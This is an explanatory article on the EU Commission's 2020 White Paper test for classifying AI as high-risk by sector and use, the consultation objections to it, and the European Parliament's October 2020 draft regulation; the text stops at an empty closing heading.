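# The EU's Sector-and-Use Test for High-Risk AI

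## The White Paper of February 2020 and how its test worked

The sector-and-use test was a proposed rule for deciding which applications of artificial intelligence (AI) should face new legal duties in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, set it out in a White Paper on 19 February 2020. An AI application counted as high-risk if an organisation used it both in a sector prone to serious harm and in a way likely to cause such harm. A few uses, such as recruitment, counted as high-risk in any sector. The test never became law in this form. The European Parliament adopted its own version in October 2020, and the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, uses different criteria to identify high-risk AI.

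The test comes from the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), numbered COM(2020) 65. A Commission white paper has no legal force. According to the *White paper* entry on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, such a paper is meant to open a debate with the public, interested parties, the Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) and so reach a political consensus. The Commission often wrote "could" because it was describing a law it might propose, and it left gaps that a legislator would have had to fill.

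### Why the Commission wanted a limited law

In 2020, data protection, non-discrimination, consumer protection, product safety and liability law already applied to AI. The European Commission worried mainly about enforcement. If nobody can reconstruct how a system reached a decision, a person who suspects discrimination has little evidence to bring to court. The law also had gaps. General EU safety law applied to products but in principle not to services, and it mostly concerned products when they entered the market, although a system that learns can change afterwards.

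The Commission had some evidence of gaps in existing law. Its High-Level Expert Group had published ethics guidelines in 2019, and more than 350 organisations tested the accompanying checklist. They reported that the law already reflected a number of the guidelines' requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Member states had also started to act alone. Germany's Data Ethics Commission wanted five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban. Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", and Malta had voluntary certification. A company selling across the EU might soon have faced a different regime in each country.

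The Commission thought a new law might be necessary, but it wanted a small one. It was trying to spread the use of AI as well as contain its risks, and it feared that an overly prescriptive law would burden small firms most. In *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), the questions and answers it published the same day, it said it was concentrating on high-risk systems to avoid "unnecessary burden for companies to innovate". It called this a risk-based approach. The approach needed a boundary between high-risk systems and the rest, and the Commission wanted one that everybody concerned could easily understand and apply.

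### What followed from being high-risk

A great deal depended on that boundary, because the European Commission planned to attach all of the new mandatory requirements to one side of it:

- Developers would train their systems on data broad enough to cover the situations needed to avoid danger, and representative enough, for instance of gender and ethnicity, to avoid unlawful discrimination.
- They would keep records of the training and test data and of their programming and training methods, and in some justified cases the data sets themselves, so that an authority could trace a bad decision back.
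- Organisations deploying a system would receive information on its purpose, its limits and its expected accuracy. Citizens would learn that they were dealing with a machine, unless this was obvious.
- Systems would have to be robust and accurate, which included giving reproducible results, coping with errors and withstanding attempts to manipulate their data.
- Humans would oversee the system, to a degree that varied with the use. Perhaps only a human could reject a claim for social security benefits, whereas an AI system could turn down a credit card application if a human could review the refusal afterwards.

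Remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, might be subject to additional, specific requirements. Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to address the risk, often the developer before release and the deployer during use. Foreign companies offering AI in the EU would have the same duties as European ones.

The Commission also wanted a prior conformity assessment, a check before marketing that a system meets the legal requirements. Such checks are familiar from EU product law, as the law firm CMS noted in *High-risk AI*. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2020), in *Press remarks by President von der Leyen on the Commission's new strategy*, compared them to the testing of cars, chemicals, cosmetics and toys. The assessment could include testing, inspection or certification, and could cover the algorithms and the training data. Where a checking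 procedure already existed for a product, the AI check would become part of it. The Commission recognised that a system that goes on learning might need repeated assessments, and that a prior check is a poor way to verify a duty to inform people. A system that failed because of its training data might have to be retrained in the EU.

The White Paper proposed no new mandatory requirements for AI systems that were not high-risk. Existing EU law would continue to apply to them in full, as it would to high-risk systems. A firm could opt in to a voluntary quality label, whose conditions would then bind it. Because the scheme had two classes, with much heavier obligations for high-risk systems, developers had good reason to care which class a product fell into.

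### The two criteria

The test takes up about a page in section 5.C of the White Paper. The European Commission first considered what is at stake, especially for safety, consumer rights and fundamental rights. It then set two "cumulative" conditions, meaning that an application must meet both to count as high-risk.

An AI application meets the sector criterion if an organisation uses it in a sector where significant risks are to be expected "given the characteristics of the activities typically undertaken". The criterion depends on the sector's ordinary activities, so one can apply it without knowing anything about the AI system. The future law would list the sectors "specifically and exhaustively", with periodic reviews and amendments as practice developed. The Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples, and a footnote suggested that those parts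 could include asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary, social security and employment services.

These were only examples, though. The Commission had promised an exhaustive list, but in February 2020 no sector was definitely on it or off it. The Commission's illustrations also varied. The police appear neither in the White Paper's examples nor in its footnote, yet the press release of the same day, the European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), gave "health, policing, or transport" as high-risk cases. Von der Leyen told reporters that the Commission would be particularly careful with certain "sectors", and the first one she named was recruitment. But every sector recruits, which is why the White Paper had to deal with recruitment separately.

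The use criterion concerns what the organisation does with the AI inside a listed sector. It is met when the manner of use makes significant risks likely. The European Commission added it because plenty of software in a dangerous sector is harmless. To judge a use, it proposed to look at the impact on the people and companies affected, and it suggested three markers:

- legal effects on their rights, or similarly significant ones;
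- a risk of injury, death or significant damage, whether material or immaterial;
- effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

Any one of the three markers is enough. This is the natural reading, and Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) also join the three with "or" in *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank. The marker about legal effects has a counterpart in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect that person "similarly significantly". Elsewhere in its own White Paper, the Commission describes immaterial damage as including loss of privacy and discrimination in access to employment. The marker about unavoidable effects depends on the choices open to a person, not on the size of the harm. An asylum seeker, for example,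 cannot take the claim to a competing authority, whereas someone who dislikes a shop's recommendations can shop elsewhere.

An earlier draft already had both criteria, but its use criterion was narrower. In *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, Drozdiak (2020) reported for Bloomberg in January 2020 that new rules in a leaked version would apply to "high-risk sectors". The draft's sample sectors were healthcare, transport, police and the judiciary. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, quote its definition of a risky use as one that can produce legal effects or that poses a risk of "injury, death or significant material damage". By February the Commission had added effects "similarly significant" to legal ones, immaterial damage, and effects that people cannot avoid. These additions extended the criterion to systems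 that injure nobody and leave everyone's legal position unchanged but seriously harm someone's prospects or privacy.

The European Commission said that requiring both criteria, rather than one, would keep the scope of the law "targeted" and provide "legal certainty". The combination limited the law to risky uses in risky sectors, which excluded a hospital's harmless software and everything in an unlisted sector. The legal certainty came almost entirely from the list of sectors. A firm whose sector was not listed could tell that it was outside the law's scope without a lawyer's opinion on its software. A firm in a listed sector could not be so sure, because the use criterion depended on the word "significant", which, as Gasparotti and colleagues pointed out, the Commission had not defined precisely.

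### The sector-independent exception

After setting out the two criteria, the European Commission wrote that there may be "exceptional instances" in which a use is high-risk whatever the sector. Its first example was the use of AI for recruitment and in situations affecting workers' rights, because of its importance to individuals and because of existing EU law on equality at work. The second was remote biometric identification, together with "other intrusive surveillance technologies". The Commission added that further uses affecting consumer rights "could be considered".

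Remote biometric identification here means identifying several people at a distance, in a public space and on a continuous basis, by checking their faces or other biometric traits against a database. Unlocking a phone with one's face is authentication and falls outside this definition. The leaked draft had placed facial recognition under a separate regulatory option. According to *AI*, a summary by the digital security industry association Eurosmart, that option could have included a temporary ban of three to five years on its use in public spaces. The published White Paper contained no ban, but it labelled remote biometric identification high-risk and promised a public debate about when, if ever, such uses might be justified. The label did not make the practice lawful, since data protection law already prohibited it in principle, with narrow exceptions.

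With the exception included, the whole rule is:

> high-risk = (sector AND use) OR exception

"Cumulative" describes only the sector and use criteria, not the exception. The law firm Covington wrote on its blog, Inside Privacy, that an application would be high-risk "only if" it met both criteria, and then reported the exception. Strictly, these statements contradict each other. Meeting one criterion alone is never enough, but an application that fails the sector criterion can still be covered by the law through the exception.

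A little logic shows how much this changes. Suppose that every excepted use is also a risky use by the Commission's own markers, as seems likely for most recruitment and surveillance. The rule then simplifies to:

> high-risk = use AND (sector OR exception)

On this version, the law covers only risky uses, and being in a listed sector is one of two ways for a risky use to be covered, so a use can be covered without meeting the sector criterion. This fits the Commission's reason for singling out recruitment, which was its significance for individuals, because that reason concerns the use.

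The simplification isn't quite exact, because the Commission wrote that recruitment uses would "always" be high-risk. Read literally, this includes software that only books interviews for applicants to a shop, even though software that books hospital appointments would not be high-risk. The use criterion normally filters out such harmless tools, but it doesn't apply to recruitment.

The exceptions also made the test less legally certain. The White Paper proposed a closed list of sectors but gave only examples of the exceptions, including an unspecified group of surveillance technologies, and left open an extension to consumers. A firm in an unlisted sector therefore could not rule out high-risk status by checking the list alone.

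### Four cases

The table applies the rule to four systems, on the assumption that the final list would have included healthcare and left out retail.

| System | Sector criterion | Use criterion | Exception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment scheduling in a hospital | Met | Normally not met | No | Not high-risk |
| Diagnostic tool in a hospital | Met | Met | No | High-risk |
| CV screening in a retail firm | Not met | Met | Yes | High-risk |
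| Credit scoring by a bank | Open | Met | Open | Open |

The European Commission wrote that healthcare may well be a listed sector, but that a flaw in a hospital's appointment scheduling system "will normally not pose risks of such significance" as to justify legislation. "Normally" allows for exceptions. A program that fills free slots in order of request can cause annoyance, but one that ranks patients by urgency is close to making a medical decision. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* disputes the example on this ground. Even in the Commission's example of an easy case, somebody has to examine what the system does.

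A diagnostic tool is more straightforward. Its sector is healthcare, and it satisfies the marker about injury and death because a patient may die if it misses a tumour. The new requirements would clearly have applied to an example von der Leyen gave, a diagnostic instrument that learns mainly from men's data and is then unfit for women. A high-risk diagnostic tool would also have stayed under the rules for medical devices. EU law already treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for medical purposes, and the European Commission wanted existing sectoral rules to go on governing whatever they already covered. The Commission was still examining the different safety and liability questions that arise when software advises a doctor, advises a patient directly or performs a medical task on a patient.

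CV screening in a retail firm shows why the White Paper included the exception. The use is plainly risky. In recital 71 of the GDPR (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*), the EU's legislators named e-recruiting without human intervention as an example of a decision that significantly affects a person. But retail was not among the sectors that the Commission mentioned, so the system would not have been high-risk under the two criteria alone. The same program could have met both criteria if a hospital had bought it to screen nurses. The exception makes both systems high-risk, so that an applicant's protection against a biased algorithm does not depend on the employer's sector.

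The White Paper leaves unclear whether credit scoring by a bank would count as high-risk. Credit scoring meets the use criterion. Recital 71 of the GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application alongside e-recruiting, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice found that such a refusal engages article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The sector criterion is harder to apply, because finance was not among the Commission's examples but nothing in the text excluded it. The Commission did use a rejected credit card application to illustrate human oversight in a passage about high-risk applications. This suggests that it may have thought of credit decisions as covered, but an example in another section does not put finance on the list of high-risk sectors.

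If the legislator had listed finance, a bank's credit scoring would have been high-risk. If not, it could still have qualified under the exception, had the legislator taken up the suggestion about consumer rights. Otherwise the system would have escaped every new requirement, although its effect on a rejected borrower was the same. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), which speaks for wholesale markets, said that financial services were not a high-risk sector. The European Banking Federation's *EBF response to the European Commission AI White Paper Consultation* (2020) pointed out that companies outside a listed sector can carry on the same activity as those inside it, a problem that listing finance would not have solved. An online shop that scores its customers before letting them pay in instalments is also assessing credit, but a list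 of sectors could have covered the bank without covering the shop.

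## The consultation of 2020 and the objections to the test

The European Commission invited comments on the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020. It received more than 1,250 contributions from around the world, according to Wahl's note *Commission* in the law journal eucrim. Most respondents filled in an online questionnaire, and several hundred sent position papers.

The best-known results come from a question about whether new obligations should apply only to high-risk applications, described as those whose potential for harm is "particularly high". It was put to respondents who thought new rules were necessary. According to Wahl, 42.5% wanted this limit and 30.6% were sceptical of it. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed with it. Science|Business (2020) reported that 42% of respondents backed new rules, but that figure comes from an earlier question about whether AI needed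 specific rules at all.

None of these figures measures support for the sector-and-use test. The question described high risk in terms of harm and did not mention sectors, so someone who disliked the sector criterion could easily have said yes. A separate question did ask about the Commission's way of identifying high-risk applications, but only respondents who had already agreed to limit the law saw it, as EDRi's *Public consultation on the "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"* explains. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote this guide to help the public respond. Even if everyone who saw the question had approved of the Commission's approach, that would have been only 42.5% of respondents. The question also referred them to section 5.B of the White Paper, although the two criteria are in section 5.C.

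The position papers are more informative. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) analysed 408 of them for the Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. Many respondents considered the definition of high-risk the most important point. At least 74 papers called it unclear or in need of improvement, a view shared by every type of respondent. At least 19 found the two-step approach inadequate, and at least five opposed a sectoral approach. These are minimum counts because the researchers recorded no more than three main arguments per paper. The counts are also a poor guide to public opinion, since respondents chose to take part and NGOs coordinated some of the answers. In July the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, also recommended revising the definition,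 according to Agence Europe's *EESC recommends that definition of risk related to artificial intelligence be reviewed*.

### The case for the test

The new duties would have been expensive for a small firm. Renda and colleagues estimated that meeting the White Paper's five requirements would cost about €29,300 for an AI product that cost €170,000 to develop. Certification would add to this, and a firm that needed a new quality management system might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. They estimated that the requirements would cost the whole industry €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion in 2025, assuming that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. By the same arithmetic, applying all five requirements to every system would have cost about ten times as much.

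Gasparotti and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy (cep) supported the Commission's approach because an American start-up can grow at home and meet the EU's requirements later, when it enters the European market, whereas a European start-up has to meet them from the beginning. Strict duties can also cancel the benefit of a system meant to automate tedious work, for instance if a human must always oversee it. They thought extending the mandatory requirements to low-risk applications could be disproportionate.

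This is a good argument for a narrow law, but it doesn't favour one way of narrowing the law over another. The sector criterion's particular advantage is predictability, and on this point its supporters were more hesitant. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), the digital industry's trade association, called the cumulative criteria "broadly, a workable approach" and wanted to keep the sector criterion as an initial filter. But it also wrote that sector "cannot be the main factor", because uses within a sector vary so much, and wanted the assessment to centre on the actual use and the likelihood of harm.

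That request is hard to fit into a cumulative test, which has no main factor because an application that fails either criterion falls outside the law. DIGITALEUROPE could have had a more precise use criterion alongside a sector list, but the law would still not have covered any firm in an unlisted sector, however it used AI.

Among other businesses, opinion differed by size. Renda and colleagues found at least five business associations and large companies that opposed the sectoral approach and preferred to assess each system in context. Only three small or medium-sized firms mentioned risk assessment, and two of them expressly supported a sectoral approach. Three firms are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. A small firm can easily check a list of sectors, while a large company that sells one system to many industries has more to lose from rules that differ by industry and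 more lawyers to assess each use.

### Harmful uses in unlisted sectors

BEUC (2020), the umbrella group of Europe's consumer organisations, called regulation by sector "confusing and unsuitable". It saw no reason to assess a biased algorithm's decisions differently in two sectors if the decisions and parameters were the same. It expected home assistants, social media feeds, streaming services and financial services to fall outside the law, and feared that consumers would assume unlisted sectors were safe. It also listed smart cars and delivery drones as omissions, but these are weaker examples because the Commission had named transport as one of its sectors.

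EDRi objected that the Commission had said little about how it would choose the sectors. It asked whether they would include policing, migration control and social media platforms, and argued that high risk should instead be determined by effects on people and their fundamental rights. Some businesses had noticed the same problem. The European Banking Federation, for example, complained about companies that do a bank's work outside the financial sector.

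The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that oversees data protection in the EU's institutions and advises on new legislation, took a similar view. In Opinion 4/2020 of 29 June, the EDPS (2020) found the concept of high risk too narrow to protect people from applications that could infringe their fundamental rights. It treated the sector-independent exception as the Commission's acknowledgement that the definition did not cover everything.

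The exception, together with the promise to review the sector list periodically, is also the best reply to the objection. It covers recruitment, workers' rights and remote biometric identification, but it may not cover credit decisions by an online shop, and social media feeds resemble its examples even less. A legislator could have added exceptions until they covered every seriously harmful use, but the sector list would then no longer have excluded any such use, and the test would have become a list of uses.

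Even then, some harms would have escaped the test because they fall on groups. The EDPS gave the example of predictive policing that slowly leads to heavy patrols in a neighbourhood. Nobody there can show that the system discriminated against them in particular, so data protection and anti-discrimination law are difficult to apply. The White Paper proposed to judge a use by its impact on the affected parties, but the EDPS wanted the assessment to include effects on the democratic process, the rule of law, the environment and concentrations of market power. The exception does little to address these concerns unless the harm to society comes from surveillance.

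### Letting an impact assessment decide

The EDPS proposed keeping both of the Commission's criteria but giving them a different function. Its proposal relies on the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a risk analysis that EU law already requires before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. The EDPS regretted that the White Paper did not explicitly mention DPIAs.

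For AI that processes personal data, the procedure would work as follows:

1. If a use meets the Commission's use criterion, the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must carry out a DPIA.
2. If the application belongs to a listed sector, this creates a presumption that it needs an assessment, and a warning that any risk may be more serious than elsewhere.
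3. The DPIA determines whether the application is high-risk.

Leaving aside that the sector presumption might be rebuttable, the change looks like this:

> Commission: high-risk = (sector AND use) OR exception
>
> EDPS: assessment = sector OR use; high-risk = result of the assessment

A harmful use would no longer have to be in a listed sector to count as high-risk. The assessor would use criteria from the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities. The criteria include whether the system scores people, monitors them systematically or makes automated decisions with legal or similar effects, and whether it processes sensitive data, data on a large scale, combined data sets or data about vulnerable people. They also include innovative technology, transfers of data outside the EU, and processing that prevents people from exercising a right or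 obtaining a service or contract. The assessor would also consider the severity and likelihood of the effects.

CV screening in a retail firm would need an assessment because of its use, without any special exception for recruitment. Credit scoring would also need one because of its use, whether by a bank or a shop. Poland's data protection authority already required a data protection impact assessment for creditworthiness assessments that use AI. A hospital's appointment system would need an assessment because of its sector, and the assessor would then find out whether it only filled free slots or ranked patients by urgency.

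The proposal would have added less work than it seems to. The EDPS thought that most deployments of AI would already meet at least one of the GDPR's conditions for a mandatory DPIA, and the authorities in Italy, Greece, Austria, the Czech Republic and Poland required one for some or all uses of AI. But if nearly every AI system that processes personal data needs a DPIA anyway, the sector presumption hardly filters anything. The outcome then depends on the assessment, and two organisations might reach different conclusions about the same product.

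Timing is also a problem. The Commission wanted a conformity assessment before a system reached the market, when the developer may not yet have a customer. A DPIA is the task of the controller, which is often that customer, so a developer could learn that its product was high-risk only after selling it. A DPIA also covers only the processing of personal data, so it could not classify software that controls a power grid. BEUC also wanted an impact assessment to determine the level of risk, but with a method set by authorities and a result that others could verify and contest. That would have reduced the differences between assessors but required more time and staff.

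### "All or nothing"

Even a better test would have put all of the new duties on one side of a single boundary. The EDPS called this an "all or nothing" approach and contrasted it with the GDPR, which treats all processing of personal data as carrying some risk. The GDPR therefore applies some duties to all processing and adds others when the risk is high. Under the White Paper, an application just below the high-risk threshold would face none of the new duties.

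The EDPS wanted some safeguards for all AI applications, including documentation, transparency about a system's goals and design, robustness, and means of accountability and redress. It also wanted to forbid some uses from the outset. The Open Society European Policy Institute (2021), part of the Open Society Foundations, likewise argued against regulating only high-risk scenarios. EDRi demanded a human rights impact assessment of every system before use, and bans on practices such as predictive policing and indiscriminate biometric surveillance.

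The usual model for a graded law was the five-level scheme of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which, as Renda and colleagues describe it, sorts systems by their potential for harm, regardless of sector. At least six position papers recommended that the EU follow it. Others proposed a matrix that combines the intensity of the potential harm with the degree of human control over the decision. BEUC also cited the German scheme but proposed basic duties, for instance on transparency, for all AI, whereas the German scheme had no special rules for the most harmless systems. The Scottish Government suggested applying the same requirements to every system, but more or less strictly according to its risk.

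In the Commission's defence, "nothing" is an exaggeration, because low-risk AI would still have been subject to consumer and equality law, and to the GDPR's layered duties if it processed personal data. A graded scheme also has more boundaries to define (four on a five-level scale), but a mistake at any one of them matters less if the duties on either side differ only slightly.

A universal layer of duties could also be expensive. Renda and colleagues estimate that the White Paper's requirements on documentation, information and robustness account for €18,750 of the €29,300 cost per product, or 64%. These are roughly the subjects that the EDPS wanted to regulate for all AI. If the universal duties had been as demanding as those for high-risk systems, most of the savings from a narrow law would have disappeared. BEUC's minimum was much cheaper, since information alone costs €3,627. The case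 for layers therefore depends on keeping the universal duties light, and the EDPS asked only for "reasonable" safeguards.

The sector-independent exception doesn't address this objection. It subjects certain uses to the full set of high-risk duties but leaves the gap between those duties and the ones for other uses unchanged. The voluntary label was the White Paper's only new measure for all other uses, and it attracted little enthusiasm. Of the 52 or more position papers that discussed it, Renda and colleagues counted at least 21 sceptics and eight clear supporters.

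### The meaning of "significant"

The Commission had left the word "significant" undefined, although both criteria depend on it. BEUC called the definition tautological because it explains high risk in terms of sectors and uses with high risks. This criticism is fair for the two main criteria but less so for the markers, since injury and death are concrete enough. BEUC's suggested replacement used the German commission's phrase "regular or significant potential for harm", which also needs a threshold.

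Gasparotti and colleagues at cep thought the definition too vague to create legal certainty. They noted that the marker about legal effects appears to have no threshold, so that, read literally, it covers any legal effect, however trivial. For example, software that sells a train ticket creates a contract, and transport was among the likely sectors, so a ticketing system that used AI might have been high-risk. Gasparotti and colleagues wanted only sufficiently significant legal effects to count, in line with the marker about injury, death and significant damage. They also found it unclear who would decide whether an application was high-risk.

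Respondents disagreed about which harms should count. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to remove immaterial damage from the definition, arguing that the term could mean anything from lost data to emotional distress and would need a subjective analysis in each case. The EDPS thought the range of harms was already too narrow. Removing immaterial damage would have made the test more predictable, but it would have weakened protection against loss of privacy, one of the main reasons for regulating AI.

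A legislator could have fixed much of this. The data protection authorities' guidelines on data protection impact assessments already listed factors for judging risk, and the Commission could have added thresholds, worked examples and an authority to settle doubtful cases. The objection is therefore less damaging than the one about unlisted sectors, which concerns the structure of the test. But relying more on guidance and case-by-case decisions to apply the use criterion would leave firms in listed sectors with less of the promised legal certainty.

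The exception resolves this objection for recruitment, which is always high-risk, so nobody has to measure how significant its effects are. For other uses, the exception adds to the uncertainty. DIGITALEUROPE warned that the clause should not be "open-ended". It asked that any additions follow a transparent procedure based on evidence and consultation, with a transition period after each change.

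### Systems that change their use

The Scottish Government agreed that the two-part rule was clear, but thought it might be too simple for complex cases. It used the Commission's example of hospital appointments. Booking appointments looks like a low-risk use, but a system that gives a patient the wrong priority could delay life-saving treatment. A list of excepted purposes, such as recruitment, would not help here, because the danger comes from the particular hospital's reliance on the system.

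This goes too far as a criticism of the rule itself. A system that can endanger patients' lives by misjudging their priority meets the marker about injury and death, and healthcare would very probably have been a listed sector. Properly applied, the two criteria would therefore make the system high-risk. The example does show that a product's name or ordinary purpose is a poor guide to its classification.

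DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, similarly argued that the same application, used for the same purpose, can pose different risks depending on how much of the task it performs, how closely humans supervise it and what training they have. It therefore proposed that both developers and deployers should carry out risk assessments. On this point it was closer to the EDPS than to the Commission, although it preferred internal governance to the mandatory pre-market checks that the Commission wanted.

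The Scottish Government's other example is harder to answer. A developer might have a system assessed for a low-risk sector, and a customer might later use it in a riskier one, perhaps after a software update. The two criteria would classify the new use correctly, but the check before marketing would not have covered it. The Commission had foreseen repeated assessments for systems that keep learning, and duties for deployers as well as developers. Neither provision ensures that anyone notices when a system with unchanged code moves to a new sector. The exception covers such a system only if its new use is one of the excepted ones.

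The Scottish Government suggested a dialogue between the developer and the regulator. A developer who wrongly thinks its system is high-risk wastes money on unnecessary requirements, while one who wrongly thinks it is low-risk may not discover the mistake until the system has harmed someone. Talking beforehand could prevent both errors, but it would take up officials' and developers' time. The Scottish Government acknowledged that the effect on small firms in particular would need consideration.

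## The European Parliament's version of October 2020

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted its own version of the test in a resolution on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies. Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), gives the vote as 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions.

In the resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law. As a rule only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Parliament request a proposal, and the Commission must give reasons if it declines. The Parliament attached a complete draft regulation with 24 articles and an annex. According to Wired-Gov's *AI rules*, a reprint of an article by the Parliament, the Parliament adopted three reports on AI that day, ahead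 of the proposal that the Commission was due to make in early 2021.

### How the White Paper's wording entered the text

The Legal Affairs Committee prepared the resolution. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the Parliament, was the Spanish socialist Ibán García del Blanco. In the passages of his draft that other members sought to amend, a technology was high-risk if a national authority concluded, after an impartial external assessment, that it carried a high risk of breaching principles such as safety, transparency or non-discrimination.

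In May 2020 two liberal members, Adrián Vázquez Lázara and Stéphane Séjourné, proposed the White Paper's test instead. Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's work, lists their amendments in *134 Amendments of Adrián VÁZQUEZ LÁZARA related to 2020/2012(INL)*. Amendment 69 repeats the Commission's phrase about "the characteristics of the activities typically undertaken" in a sector. Amendment 488 turns the two criteria into points (a) and (b) of an article, joined by "and". An exhaustive annex would list the technologies that met both, and national authorities would check only whether those technologies complied with their duties. Another amendment names healthcare, transport, energy and finance as sectors, "notably, but not exclusively".

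Two centre-right members, Andrzej Halicki and Axel Voss, proposed a different definition, recorded in Parltrack's *143 Amendments of Andrzej HALICKI related to 2020/2012(INL)*. Intended use and "critical sectors" still mattered, but a technology was high-risk only if its autonomous operation could cause significant harm in a random and unpredictable way.

The final text combines all three approaches. It keeps the rapporteur's external assessment and adds the two cumulative criteria and an exhaustive annex, but drops the Commission's phrase about typical activities. It measures the severity of harm almost exactly as Halicki had suggested, by the extent of the harm, the number of people affected, the total value of the damage and the harm to society. The test is therefore partly an assessment and partly a list, which causes most of its ambiguities.

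### The definition and the assessment

The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), which the committee tabled on 8 October, contains the English wording of the test. The European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020) contains the adopted version in Romanian. The adopted version is the same in substance, with some article numbers corrected.

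Under Article 4(e) of the draft regulation, "high risk" means a significant risk that a technology will injure or harm individuals or society "in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules". Anyone assessing this risk must consider the technology's specific use or purpose, its sector and the severity of the expected harm. Paragraph 14 of the resolution names the same three factors, but only the sector and the specific use "should be considered cumulatively".

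The European Parliament defined harm broadly, to include mental injury, financial loss, loss of a job or an educational opportunity, undue restriction of free choice or expression, and loss of privacy. It also included harm to society, which partly addresses the EDPS's complaint that the White Paper considered only the affected parties. But the harm must breach fundamental rights and safety rules, a condition absent from the White Paper's three markers. Read literally, this excludes a technology that seriously harms people but does so lawfully.

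The White Paper had left open who would classify a system. The Parliament gave the job to an independent public authority in each member state, which would proceed in three steps:

1. It assesses whether the technology is high-risk, taking into account any self-assessment by the developer or deployer.
2. If so, it checks whether the technology complies with the regulation's duties, and goes on monitoring it.
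3. If the result is positive, it issues a "European certificate of ethical compliance".

Paragraph 13 requires that the classification "always" follow from an external assessment made in advance. This would have protected the public against developers who underestimate the risks of their own products, but it would have been less predictable for firms than a sector list. Read literally, paragraph 13 requires even a firm in an unlisted sector to obtain a decision from an authority. The Parliament wanted to limit the burden on companies, especially small ones, and suggested using existing tools such as the lists that data protection law provides for impact assessments. It did not explain how an authority would combine such a list with the Parliament's own annex.

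To keep national authorities from disagreeing with one another, the Commission would have drawn up a common list of high-risk technologies with their help. It would have done so by delegated act, a measure that supplements a law or changes non-essential parts of it under powers the law grants to the Commission. The Commission could have updated the annex in the same way. Its power would have lasted five years, and either the Parliament or the Council could have blocked a change by objecting within three months, or six if one of them extended the deadline. The White Paper had promised periodic reviews of the sector list but had not settled the procedure.

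Some rules would also have applied to technologies below the high-risk threshold. Article 5 requires all AI to respect EU law, human dignity, autonomy and safety, though much of the article only restates existing law. Article 17 subjects all AI to governance standards set by the national authorities. Developers of technologies that were not high-risk could also apply for the certificate voluntarily, much as under the White Paper's quality label.

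### The two lists in the annex

The European Parliament's annex contains separate lists of eight sectors and fourteen uses. The table pairs each sector with the uses that most obviously belong to it.

| High-risk sector | High-risk uses or purposes |
|---|---|
| Employment | Recruitment |
| Education | Grading and assessment of students |
| Healthcare | Medical treatments and procedures |
| Transport | Automated driving; traffic management |
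| Energy | Energy production and distribution |
| Public sector (asylum, migration, border controls, judiciary, social security services) | Allocation of public funds; public sector decisions with a significant and direct impact on rights and obligations |
| Defence and security | Autonomous military systems |
| Finance, banking, insurance | Granting loans; trading, brokering, taxation, etc. |
| No obvious sector | Electoral processes and political campaigns; waste management; emissions control |

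The Parliament turned the Commission's example sectors into a definite list and added employment, education, finance, and defence and security. In the same resolution it regretted that the White Paper had left out military aspects.

The Parliament's bigger change was to list the uses, whereas the White Paper's use criterion required a judgement in each case. The White Paper left the status of a bank's credit scoring unclear, but under the Parliament's version it is a fairly easy case, because finance is a listed sector and granting loans is a listed use. The Parliament called its list "exhaustive", yet one entry ends in "etc.", and another, "medical treatments and procedures", could cover anything from a surgical robot to a reminder to take a pill. An authority would still have had to consider the severity of the harm to distinguish between the two.

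Three of the high-risk uses do not clearly fit any of the listed sectors. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) had used political advertising on Facebook to show how the White Paper's test could miss a serious harm, since advertising is a low-risk sector. The Parliament listed political campaigns as a high-risk use but did not list advertising, the media or political parties as a sector. If a system must meet both the sector and use criteria to count as high-risk, the EESC's example would still not qualify.

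### Biometric identification without an exception

The Parliament's draft has no general exception like the White Paper's. It covers recruitment in its annex and remote biometric identification in an article of its own.

Article 12 is stricter than anything in the White Paper. Only public authorities may use biometric data for remote identification in public areas, and only for purposes of substantial public interest. They must disclose the use, keep it proportionate, and limit it to specific objectives, places and periods. So a shopping centre could not use facial recognition to identify its visitors.

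The placement of Article 12 weakens this rule. It is in Chapter II, which under Article 6 applies only to high-risk technologies, and the annex does not list biometric identification as a use or retail as a sector. Article 16 of the adopted text, in the Parliament's Romanian version, confirms that Articles 6 to 12 do not apply to technologies outside the high-risk category. Taken literally, the draft would have forbidden the shopping centre's system only if it were high-risk, and the annex gives no ground for classifying it that way. The Parliament can hardly have intended this, since Article 12 describes the specific risks of such identification and reserves it to the state. A separate article is a reasonable way to regulate an especially intrusive practice, but this one should have applied regardless of the risk assessment's outcome.

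### Are the criteria cumulative?

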